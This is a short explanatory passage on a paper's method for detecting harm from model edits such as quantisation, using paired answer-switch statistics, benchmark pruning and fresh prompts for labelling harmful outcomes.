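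According to the paper, numerical errors can switch some answers even when nobody has changed the model. A count of switches alone is therefore not evidence of harm, but a clear excess of right-to-wrong switches over wrong-to-right ones is. In one experiment, the researchers quantised part of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attention computation. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 points, but the test gave a p-value of 0.000017 because it compared the models question by question.

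Questions that both models answer equally well add computation but no evidence. The researchers recommend leaving out questions whose answers are unlikely to switch, and one method for doing this cut a large benchmark by almost half while keeping most of the switches. For an edit, a tester could use the original model's margins to decide which questions to leave out, but would still need the full set to report accuracy, because the shortened set contains too many difficult questions.

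Accuracy covers only one kind of harm. For other kinds, the tester can read the flagged responses, define a label for the harmful outcome and compare how often that outcome occurs in the two models. This comparison needs new prompts on the same subject. Reusing the flagged prompts would exaggerate the problem, because the tester selected them for having the largest changes among thousands.
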